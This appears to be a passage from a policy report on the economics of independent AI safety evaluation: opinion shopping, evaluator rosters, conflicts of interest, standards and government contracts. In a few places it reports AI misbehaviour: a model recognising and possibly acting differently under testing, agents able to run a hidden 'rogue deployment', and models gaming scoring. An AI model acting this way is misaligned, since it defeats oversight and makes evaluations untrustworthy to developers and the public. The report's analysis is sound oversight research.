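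The dismissals aren't evidence that OpenAI pressured a paid vendor. OpenAI dismissed its own employees, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute takes no fees, and METR had already published its report in August. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of the four organisations in its embedded assessments.

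## Whether developers change evaluators to get better results

Opinion shopping means choosing or changing assessors to get a more favourable result. Cutting ties with METR after the report on the Hugging Face breach would have been a crude example, but OpenAI kept METR. A developer can also shop in less visible ways. It can pick a lenient evaluator at the start, so it never receives a bad report. It can commission several tests and publish the best one. Or it can run the evaluations itself, as developers already do for about two-thirds of those in their system cards.

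When a developer drops an evaluator or brings its work in-house, the evaluator's name disappears from the list of testers. But there may be no sign that a developer picked a lenient evaluator or withheld the results of one of several tests.

### How choosing among honest tests creates bias

Shopping among evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 50, and each evaluator is equally likely to score it 40, 50 or 60, depending on which tests it happens to run. A single published score will be 50 on average. If the developer commissions three evaluators and publishes only the best score, the average rises to 56.7, and the public sees a 60 about 70 per cent of the time. With more precise tests that gave 49, 50 or 51, publishing only the best of three scores would add less than one point on average.

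The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp used this mechanism in 2009 to explain why credit ratings failed before the financial crisis. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economic researchers, they argued that rating agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond. The issuer then publishes all of them, because investors pay more when they are more certain. Agencies disagree more about complicated products, and beyond some level of complexity the issuer does better by publishing only the best rating. This would explain why ratings showed no obvious inflation until products became complicated, even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. Issuers may also make a product more complex to get a wider spread of ratings.

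On this theory, AI developers gain the most from shopping for an evaluator when evaluators' methods differ most, as they probably do in tests for scheming. Shopping is less useful for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak either works or it doesn't.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that may inflate their ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency shows its report to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating. In many cases, the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

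A developer with a dangerous model is more likely to get a clearance it can publish if it hires more evaluators, even if they are all honest. If each independent evaluator wrongly clears such a model one time in five on a pass-or-fail safety test, the chance of at least one clearance is 20 per cent with one evaluator, 36 per cent with two and 49 per cent with three.

The model also predicts that agencies inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them more business, which is the usual worry about buyer power. The mortgage market before the crisis also had few large buyers of ratings. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the American regulator examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business.

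In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three main credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, in their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for favorable ones. They argued that issuers should therefore also have to disclose every rating they request. OpenAI's promise that fees don't depend on results likewise doesn't stop it from commissioning two tests and mentioning only one. Even compulsory disclosure wouldn't stop a company from approaching only evaluators that it expects to be lenient.

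Readers could correct for shopping if they knew how many tests there had been. Brian Clarkson, then president of the credit rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

Meta did something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before launching Llama 4. A handful of developers could test many versions and withdraw the scores they disliked. Dave and colleagues report that, in the paper's simulations, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A model with a lead of that size wins about 57 per cent of votes against the other model. Some of Meta's gain may have been genuine, since one version can be better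 than another. The Arena also measures popularity rather than safety.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, it counted the highest score that any of several checkpoints achieved, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Selecting scores this way errs on the side of caution because it makes a model look more dangerous rather than safer.

### How companies shop for auditors

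An unfavourable audit opinion tends to lower a company's share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have good reason to shop for an auditor who will give a better one. Early American studies nevertheless concluded that this didn't work, because companies that changed auditors generally didn't get better opinions.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it switches auditors is the wrong way to test whether switching helps. Suppose a struggling company has a 90 per cent chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 70 per cent chance if it switches. If it switches, it will probably still get a bad opinion, and the comparison would suggest that switching achieved nothing, although it cut the risk by 20 percentage points.

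Lennox instead estimated each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion both with its existing auditor and with a new one, using data on British companies that kept their auditors and those that switched. He found that companies with more to gain from switching did so more often, as would be expected if companies shop successfully for favourable opinions.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. The companies may have been waiting to learn what the old auditor would conclude, or may have wanted to give the new one less time to find problems.

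Boards' audit committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. When they disapproved, their independent members were more likely to leave. Arrangements that rely on a board committee to settle disputes, such as Transluce's at OpenAI, may face the same risk.

The 17 per cent figure relies on predicted opinions, so its accuracy depends on Lennox's model of how auditors decide. It also implies that most dismissals had other causes. But later studies also found opinion shopping, including one, reported by Compliance Week, that covered more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners.

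*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls mainly where auditors faced strong competition. This fits the prediction of Bolton and colleagues, and it suggests that the shortage of AI evaluators has one benefit, since a developer unhappy with Apollo's test for scheming has few other evaluators to turn to. Brundage and colleagues want many more evaluators, which could make shopping easier, but they also recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent it.

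### The rule on disclosing a change of auditor

American rules make it hard to drop an auditor quietly. When a listed company changes auditors, it must promptly file a public notice (Form 8-K). It must disclose any disagreements with the old auditor and any modified opinions from the two preceding years. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, it must also say whether its audit committee recommended or approved the change, and ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. When Lennox wrote, the outgoing auditor also had to notify the regulator, so that the regulator could spot companies that failed to file.

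The notice can be costly. Lennox cites a 1982 study in which share prices fell when companies disclosed disagreements. The rule doesn't prevent shopping, which he still found in the United States, but it lets the old auditor contradict the company in public.

No comparable rule covers AI evaluators. A developer can leave an evaluator's name off its next system card without explaining why, and the evaluator's contract may bar the evaluator from giving the reason.

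### Who tested which model

Outsiders therefore have to compare the testers of one model with those of the next. The table combines names from system cards, the Future of Life Institute's survey and evaluators' own reports. These lists are incomplete, so a missing name doesn't prove that an evaluator didn't test the model. "New" means only that the evaluator hasn't appeared earlier in the table for that developer.

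| Model | Known outside evaluators | Entries, exits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | METR new |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Apollo, UK AISI, US AISI | All three new |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | No confirmed exit |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, UK AISI, US AISI | Pattern Labs new |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, Apollo | No confirmed exit |
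| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | No confirmed exit |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo, SecureBio, UK AISI, unnamed red-teamers | SecureBio new; no METR test confirmed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | METR listed again |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo, SecureBio, UK AISI | All three had tested GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | SecureBio returned; others unconfirmed |
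| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo | Apollo new |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI, Andon Labs, Apollo | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | UK AISI | No confirmed exit |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | METR, UK AISI | METR new as a tester |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | No confirmed exit |
| Google's Gemini models | Often unnamed | Impossible to trace |

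Some evaluators that appear to have left have only changed their names. Pattern Labs became Irregular, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. An automated count of names would record these changes as two departures and two arrivals.

METR's absence from the GPT-5.5 evaluations doesn't look like a dismissal. METR had just assessed OpenAI in its pilot with four developers, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol two months later. UK AISI also returned after its awkward finding about GPT-5.5's safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the institute under alignment and monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour). But a list of names wouldn't show whether a developer had kept an evaluator and moved it away from the subject on which it found problems.

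In SecureBio's latest test, an unfavourable finding led to a fix. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that it got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biology filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding was probably not very damaging to OpenAI.

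### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's withdrawal from the Opus 4.6 assessment is the only exit in the table with a stated reason. Anthropic gave Apollo one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments that would take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February.

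Apollo co-wrote and endorsed this explanation, which adds that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence either way. The statement is rather like an outgoing auditor's letter. Without it, Apollo's departure between its preliminary findings and the launch would have looked suspicious, because the opinion-shopping dismissals Lennox studied also came late.

Anthropic could still have given Apollo more time. The system card doesn't say whether Apollo asked for a delay or whether Anthropic considered one.

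UK AISI had three working days with an early checkpoint of the same model and did report results. It found no sabotage of safety research on its tasks. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, but when asked to pick which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80 per cent of the time. UK AISI warned that the model might therefore behave differently in real use. UK AISI and Apollo ran different tests, which may explain why only Apollo saw the model mention testing so often.

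According to METR's review (2026), Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk cited outside testing as one reason for finding no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. UK AISI's results could support that claim, but Apollo's couldn't be used as evidence either way. When a cautious evaluator declines to give a verdict, the published evidence comes from the evaluators that gave one. This can make a model look safer than it is, even if the developer never meant to choose evaluators for favorable results.

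### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

A developer can also remove an outside evaluator by buying it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes software for testing and red-teaming AI applications. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. The deal had not yet closed when it was announced.

OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* cited PitchBook figures that Promptfoo had raised $23 million and that investors had valued it at $86 million in July 2025. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo reported that the company had 23 staff and that about 130,000 developers used its software each month. They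 promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other companies' models.

Promptfoo mostly sold businesses tools for testing their own applications, and it isn't among the known pre-release testers of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's purchase of the company doesn't look like an attempt to silence a critic. But a business comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's may now be using a tool that OpenAI owns. Because the code is open, outsiders can check it for bias or maintain their own version.

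A developer would do much more harm by buying a pre-release tester such as Apollo than by dropping it. An evaluator that one developer drops can still work for the others, but rivals would be unlikely to trust a developer-owned evaluator with their unreleased models, so the whole market would lose an evaluator.

### What shopping would look like

If developers punished bad news, exits would cluster after adverse findings, and so far they don't. Seven published findings since 2025 stand out as especially costly to a developer. For three of them, it's too early to tell whether the evaluator will be invited back. After the other four, the developer worked with the evaluator again:

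- Anthropic gave Apollo access to Opus 4.6 after Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4.
- Anthropic let METR review its August 2026 risk report after METR had found the evidence in the February one inadequate.
- OpenAI used UK AISI again after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.
- OpenAI invited METR back after the Hugging Face investigation.

Four cases can't rule out much, because even if developers dropped evaluators after three in ten such findings, there would still be a 24 per cent chance of seeing four returns in a row. The four cases also involve some of the best-known evaluators, whose absence journalists would notice. A developer could drop a small vendor without outsiders noticing, especially if it had never named the vendor.

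The most suspicious pattern would be an evaluator leaving after it reports bad results and a competitor testing for the same risk on the next model. Departures for innocent reasons should usually look different. An evaluator that was short of staff would probably disappear from several developers' system cards at about the same time. Evaluators must sometimes be short of staff, since OpenAI alone released at least four major models between April and November 2026. If a developer no longer needed an evaluator's expertise, the subject would disappear from the card along with the evaluator.

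When a developer drops an evaluator for security reasons, the decision can be hard to distinguish from punishment. Anthropic kept working with Irregular after the break-ins, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. If Anthropic had dropped Irregular, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it was protecting the public from another accident or punishing the company for the embarrassment.

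None of these signs would reveal a developer that had picked a lenient evaluator from the start. To detect that, researchers would need several evaluators to test the same models for the same risk. The researchers could then see whether some evaluators were consistently easier to satisfy and whether developers hired those more often.

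## How developers' purchases shape what evaluators study and sell

A developer can influence the evidence about AI safety by buying some kinds of test and not others, without asking anyone to soften a report. Several organisations test whether models can help with cyberattacks, so researchers could compare how lenient those organisations are. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outsider that had explicitly assessed a frontier developer's safety culture, such as whether its staff cut corners before a launch.

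Repeat orders make an established test much cheaper per run. Suppose a set of cyberattack tasks costs $600,000 to build and $50,000 to run on each model. A vendor that runs the tasks once spends $650,000. If it runs them 12 times, the average cost falls to $100,000. The orders also pay for specialists and software that help the vendor win the next cyber contract. A review of safety culture would consist largely of interviews with one company's staff, so a vendor could reuse much less of the work. If no developer wanted to buy such a review, the vendor would need a grant, and would still need the company's permission to interview its staff.

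Small vendors can do little work on subjects that no client will pay for. In *Third-Party Evals*, a talk about its early work, the vendor Harmony Intelligence described a staff of four research engineers who worked only on catastrophic risks, mostly cyberattacks and models' ability to act on their own. Its evaluation clients were two leading AI developers, a government and a grant-maker, and a typical project measured one risk in one frontier model.

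### What outsiders test and what they leave out

The table uses Brundage and colleagues' account of evaluations that involved non-public access. Some of the explanations are theirs and others are inferences.

| Subject | Outside testing by January 2026 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models' biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber abilities | Main focus | Developers' safety policies cover these risks |
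| Models' tendency to deceive | Increasingly common | Specialists such as Apollo already had tests |
| Jailbreaks | Some, by specialised vendors | Clear results that developers can act on |
| Misuse split into harmless-looking pieces across many accounts | Rare | Testers need to look like ordinary customers, and may have to break the terms of use |
| Whether safeguards would stop a clearly defined attacker | Little | Developers' claims are often too vague to check |
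| Governance and internal processes | Little | Outsiders usually can't see them |
| Safety culture | None known | No established method and no regular buyer |
| Emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm | Not a main focus | Company policies cover these only partly, and the Californian and New York safety laws don't cover them |

Developers may also hire ordinary security firms to test their networks, which a survey of AI evaluations could easily miss.

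Some of the gaps have narrowed since January. Donors funded METR's pilot study of how four developers use AI internally, a subject on which developers had rarely commissioned work. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans' knowledge.

Developers have good reasons to buy tests for the gravest risks. A model that helped someone create a pandemic could kill millions of people, and with so few evaluators available, it makes sense to test for that first. Developers also tie some of their safety measures to dangerous abilities like this, so a test result can change what they do. But these reasons don't justify neglecting to evaluate how companies are run. A developer can correctly identify a dangerous ability and then fail to contain the model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging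 Face breach. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a favourable result for a company's best-known product may be weak evidence about an internal tool with broader permissions.

Experts are also concerned about more than a few technical risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about risks ranging from fraud and overreliance to weapons and AI systems with unintended goals. Its first conclusion was that many of these risks could have catastrophic outcomes.

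Donors and governments have also influenced what evaluators study. Apollo was already studying scheming when it was funded by donations, so developers' fees can't explain why it chose the subject. Leicht argues that donors concerned about safety paid for tests of more distant risks that the commercial market wouldn't cover. He also points out that some of these donors fund policy groups that campaign for more use of evaluations, which would create more work for the evaluators they support. Tax-funded government institutes test for many of the same biological and cyber risks as paid vendors, which suggests that the focus on these risks would continue even if developers stopped paying.

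Some gaps exist because nobody yet knows how to do the tests. After government institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, UK AISI reported that they agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems, not just models, but had not settled how.

### How Apollo, Irregular and Goodfire have changed

Apollo Research became a for-profit company partly because demand from developers was growing. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and said it wanted to help create that market. It raised a seed round (early investment) to build products, while donors continued to pay for part of its policy work and research.

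Apollo Research's first product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. One part blocks dangerous actions as they happen, and another analyses past ones. The company's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presents it as a tool for organisations that run hundreds of agents and can't check every line of code by hand. Investors' money and expected demand from other businesses therefore seem to have driven Watcher's development more than orders from OpenAI or Anthropic did.

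Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, saw the danger that customers would change the company's priorities. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argued that improving an AGI safety product for the customer should also make frontier AI safer, without pulling work away from the frontier. That condition is hard to meet, because a business will probably pay to stop an agent leaking passwords long before it pays to detect scheming. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats, and later a second of six, for directors who are independent of its investors and can put its mission first, though the other directors could presumably outvote them.

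Four months after its change of status, Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that testing current models for scheming had become its second priority, behind what it called the "Science of Scheming". In the new programme, Apollo studies whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo said it made the change because tests of today's models can't predict what the next generation will do.

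This is fairly good evidence that a vendor can follow its own view of what to research, since Apollo ranked these evaluations second even though it had reported growing demand for them. But Apollo still called evaluation campaigns central to the programme. It needs to observe models from several developers to distinguish general patterns from one model's quirks, so even its more fundamental research depends on developers' cooperation.

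Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo also tested developers' own monitoring systems in 2026, with one pilot on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent's next action should go ahead, and another on OpenAI's Codex auto-review. In October Apollo said it was moving from this work to mainly embedded evaluations. Two weeks earlier it had argued that testing a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators in. Apollo's research view and its customers' plans therefore led to the same change, and the dates don't show which mattered more.

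Apollo has a conflict of interest as a tester because its own monitor, Watcher, does much the same job as the developers' monitors it was attacking. If customers thought those monitors were weak, Apollo might sell more copies of Watcher. This conflict would encourage Apollo to be too harsh, whereas the usual worry about fees is that a vendor will be too lenient. It could also make a developer reluctant to show Apollo how its monitor works. There is no sign of either problem so far, and OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses it found.

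Irregular's early work followed developers' demand much more directly, because its founders began by asking AI companies which problems they couldn't solve. But companies are unlikely to name a problem they haven't noticed or don't want an outsider to examine.

Goodfire's tools for looking inside a model could help outsiders check whether it is hiding something. They can also help a developer find faults in a training run, as Goodfire is doing at OpenAI. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for finding faults, so Goodfire may put more of its effort there, even if helping outsiders check models would be more valuable to the public.

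### Selling training data to the companies being graded

Some firms sell developers training data and then grade the models trained on it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) discuss Scale AI, which supplies training data and also runs SEAL, a private ranking of models. They argue that such a firm has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients' models. Maini had a stake in the subject because he also worked for DatologyAI, a data company.

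A promise that evaluation fees don't depend on results would do little to reduce this conflict. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 from a developer for evaluations and $10 million for training data. The promise covers only 2 per cent of the money the firm might lose by publishing a bad grade. The firm would be just as dependent on the developer if it did the evaluation for free. Mercor's revenue shows how large the training-data business can be. In the earlier formula for when hiding bad news pays, the client's share therefore has to include profits from everything the vendor sells to that client.

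Bansal and Maini also argue that a firm can favour its clients without meaning to. People who write training examples develop preferences about what a good answer looks like. If the same people later grade models, they may prefer the ones trained on their examples.

To test this, Bansal and Maini used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for the staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' answers to about 800 new questions. GPT-4o picked the copy trained on its own answers 51 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 61 per cent of the time.

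Bansal and Maini calculated a self-bias of 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude. Both figures come from the same gap of 93 answers, divided by different totals, so they don't show that GPT-4o was the more biased judge. Nearly all the bias was Claude's if the two copies were equally good, but it was GPT-4o's if the copy trained on Claude's answers deserved to win 61 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o put its own copy 7 points ahead on Chatbot Arena's scale, while Claude put its own 81 points ahead. The bias among human graders could be larger or smaller.

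The same problem could affect safety tests. A vendor might sell a developer thousands of examples of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and later test the model on similar requests. The model could do well because it has learned what that vendor considers dangerous, and still fail when a criminal phrases a request differently.

Keeping the test questions secret helps, but it doesn't remove graders' preferences. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI developers, evaluators, customers and funders, and compared public tests with tests whose questions and scoring weights were hidden. Hiding them brought most test scores closer to how satisfied customers were with the models, but moved a few further away. The simulation is simplified, and its designers treat it as a source of hypotheses. A more direct remedy would be to have the model graded by a firm that sold the developer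 no training data.

### How buyers help write the standards

Developers also influence evaluators by publishing advice on what a good evaluation is. A 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, describes how outside tests can support its members' own testing. Members first test a model for dangerous abilities and then, if it crosses a threshold, test the safeguards. They choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. The report leaves out wider auditing of companies but allows for outsiders who use their own methods. The Forum says it is describing current practice, not prescribing standards. But when a few of its members buy most of the work, evaluators have good reason to offer what the report describes.

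In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report which claim they are testing, how much computing they allowed and which harness they used (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). It also asks them to check for misleadingly high or low results. This is mostly good advice. METR, for example, first estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from gaming the scoring.

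Some of the advice is also convenient for OpenAI. The company asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, because customers are likely to use it. That is reasonable for OpenAI's models, but the company also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing different developers' models. This could favour OpenAI's models if it trained them to work with Codex. OpenAI also warns that a test of safeguards can exaggerate a problem if the testers have too large a budget. This is true, but OpenAI could also use it to discount expensive jailbreaks.

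The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which OpenAI says needs more work. OpenAI hopes the recommendations will inform national and international standards. If they do, vendors may get clear rules for testing abilities and safeguards well before they get any for misalignment.

Other standards have also begun with subjects that developers already test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting results, drew on consultation with 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and started with chemical and biological risks. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that CAISI works "in close concert with industry and the scientific community". A network of government institutes has published guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), with specific advice on bringing out a model's full abilities. Evaluators wrote their own standard, AEF-1,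 but it deals with the conditions for their work, not which risks they should cover.

A Delphi study may show where evaluators and their customers disagree. Experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The study aims to find out which standards the field can agree on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed existing evaluation practices, and the results fed into the study. ALTER (2026), a grant-funded nonprofit that lent the project a staff member, reported in mid-2026 that the Delphi process was complete and the team was writing up the results.

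The most useful result would be a comparison of auditors' and developers' answers. If auditors strongly favoured a practice that developers opposed, and few commissioned evaluations used it, buyer power would be one plausible reason. But auditors may favour a practice because it would bring them more work.

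## Whether governments, businesses and insurers can replace developers' money

A vendor would have less to fear from an unhappy developer if it could get enough revenue from other customers. Governments already buy AI evaluations, some businesses pay to test the AI products they build or use, and insurers need a way to judge the risks they cover. But a vendor may need a lot of money from these groups to become less dependent on one large client.

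Suppose a vendor earns $5 million a year, of which $2 million, or 40 per cent, comes from one developer. It wants to reduce that share to 15 per cent, the limit in some rules for financial auditors, while keeping the developer's $2 million. Its total revenue would have to reach $13.3 million, so revenue from other clients would have to nearly quadruple, from $3 million to $11.3 million. At 50 per cent growth a year, that would take a little over three years.

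Reducing a developer's share of a vendor's revenue to 15 per cent would take longer if the developer ordered more tests in the meantime. At that share, the vendor needs $5.67 from other customers for every dollar from the developer, so an extra $500,000 order would require another $2.8 million from elsewhere. Irregular says its work for the leading developers grew over the past year, and a vendor in that position could become more dependent on one of them even if it won many new customers.

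Turning work away would be quicker. If the vendor accepted only about $530,000 of the developer's orders, the developer's share of its revenue would fall to 15 per cent at once. But the vendor would lose 29 per cent of its revenue, and the developer would have to find another tester or go without.

### What governments buy

UK AISI tests unreleased models itself but also hires outside suppliers. Its first contracts were small and awarded without open competition. In January 2024, DSIT, the ministry that runs the institute, hired Pattern Labs (now Irregular) for cyber evaluations and advice (DSIT, 2024). Another DSIT notice shows that it hired Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, to build test tasks. It later raised the value of both contracts by exactly half. In *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, DSIT said that only Turing Innovations could supply the red-teaming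 it wanted.

By October 2024 the institute wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests. Contracts Finder (2025), an official register, lists a contract to run a fund for buying tests from outsiders. The institute also hired the AI company Faculty to map the safeguards of closed AI systems (Contracts Finder, 2024). Another Contracts Finder entry shows that it hired the consultancy Capgemini as it tried to stimulate a wider market for safety research. The largest contract, in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), went to Rethink Priorities UK.

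| Supplier | Work | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Test tasks | January–March 2024 | £232,518 |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Cyber evaluations and advice | February–April 2024 | £293,151 |
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | Signed March 2024 | £160,750 |
| Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | October 2024–March 2025 | £2,300,000 |
| Faculty | Mapping safeguards | November 2024–March 2025 | £298,630 |
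| Rethink Priorities | Cyberattack tasks | December 2024–September 2025 | £545,000 |
| Capgemini | Helping to develop the market | December 2024–March 2025 | £1,875,000 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomy | Signed July 2025 | £5,000,000 |

These eight contracts total about £10.7 million, more than half of it for Rethink Priorities and Rethink Priorities UK. The list is probably incomplete, and the company that signs a contract doesn't always do all the work. DSIT's *Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* (2024) names Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor for the cyberattack tasks. Smarter Society may also have passed on much of its £2.3 million to evaluators.

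If the £5 million contract lasted only a year, it could supply most of the $8.3 million that the vendor in the example is missing. But 18 organisations bid for it, so a vendor couldn't count on winning. The number of bids also suggests that evaluators are less scarce when a customer wants people to build tests and doesn't need the report to come from a well-known evaluator.

Outside suppliers' work for UK AISI reaches frontier models before release, because several developers give the institute early checkpoints. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. The suppliers seem mostly to provide tests and research, while the institute runs the tests on unreleased models and decides what to report. A firm that builds a cyberattack task for UK AISI doesn't judge OpenAI's model, so it has no findings to soften, which is an advantage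 over working for OpenAI directly. But the developer still decides what UK AISI can test.

The American institute, CAISI, has much less money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The vendor in the example would need extra revenue equal to 83 per cent of CAISI's 2026 budget.

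Suppliers may also receive much less than the maximum value of their contracts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, chose five suppliers, including SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), and set a ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a contract database, shows that the government had committed only $331,800 to SecureBio, 11 per cent of the ceiling. Another database, HigherGov, lists an order worth up to $2.1 million for cyber tasks to test frontier models. NIST had committed $813,700 of that to the supplier, Analygence.

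In May 2026 CAISI also agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and said its renegotiated partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The EU's AI Office has put €9.08 million into a tender for outside help with assessing general-purpose models, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. A consortium led by FAR.AI won that part and will work on it for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names three members and three subcontractors. If all six shared the money equally, each would get €100,000 a year, which might pay for one specialist.

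The consortium will assess frontier models, but its announcement includes no promise of access to unreleased ones. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, ties the work to the office's legal powers to evaluate models and restrict their availability. Those powers could eventually make the EU a more important customer than its budget suggests.

Some public spending on AI testing goes to organisations other than the specialists that test frontier models. Deloitte and Capgemini have contracts, and the consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it was working on another part of the EU tender. In January 2026 Britain awarded £10.5 million to the operator of its National Physical Laboratory for a new measurement centre, partly to support companies that check AI products (Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) gives the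 amount). The award is almost as large as the eight UK AISI contracts combined.

### What businesses buy

The Information found from sales data in spring 2025 that corporate customers had been slow to buy software for testing AI. Weights & Biases, for instance, which makes tools for AI developers, had revenue running at $50 million a year by December 2024, but only 2 per cent, or about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for running and testing AI models. The vendor in the earlier example would need new business worth about eight times Weave's annual revenue.

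Demand has probably grown since then, because many more companies now run AI agents. Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy, had many users, but its code is open source, so the number of users is better evidence of interest in testing than of willingness to pay for it.

Businesses rarely test unreleased frontier models. A bank that builds a customer-service agent will test it with the bank's own instructions and data, usually on a model that is already on sale. The bank might discover that the agent reveals account details to strangers, but it can't test a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint of the model unless the developer supplies one.

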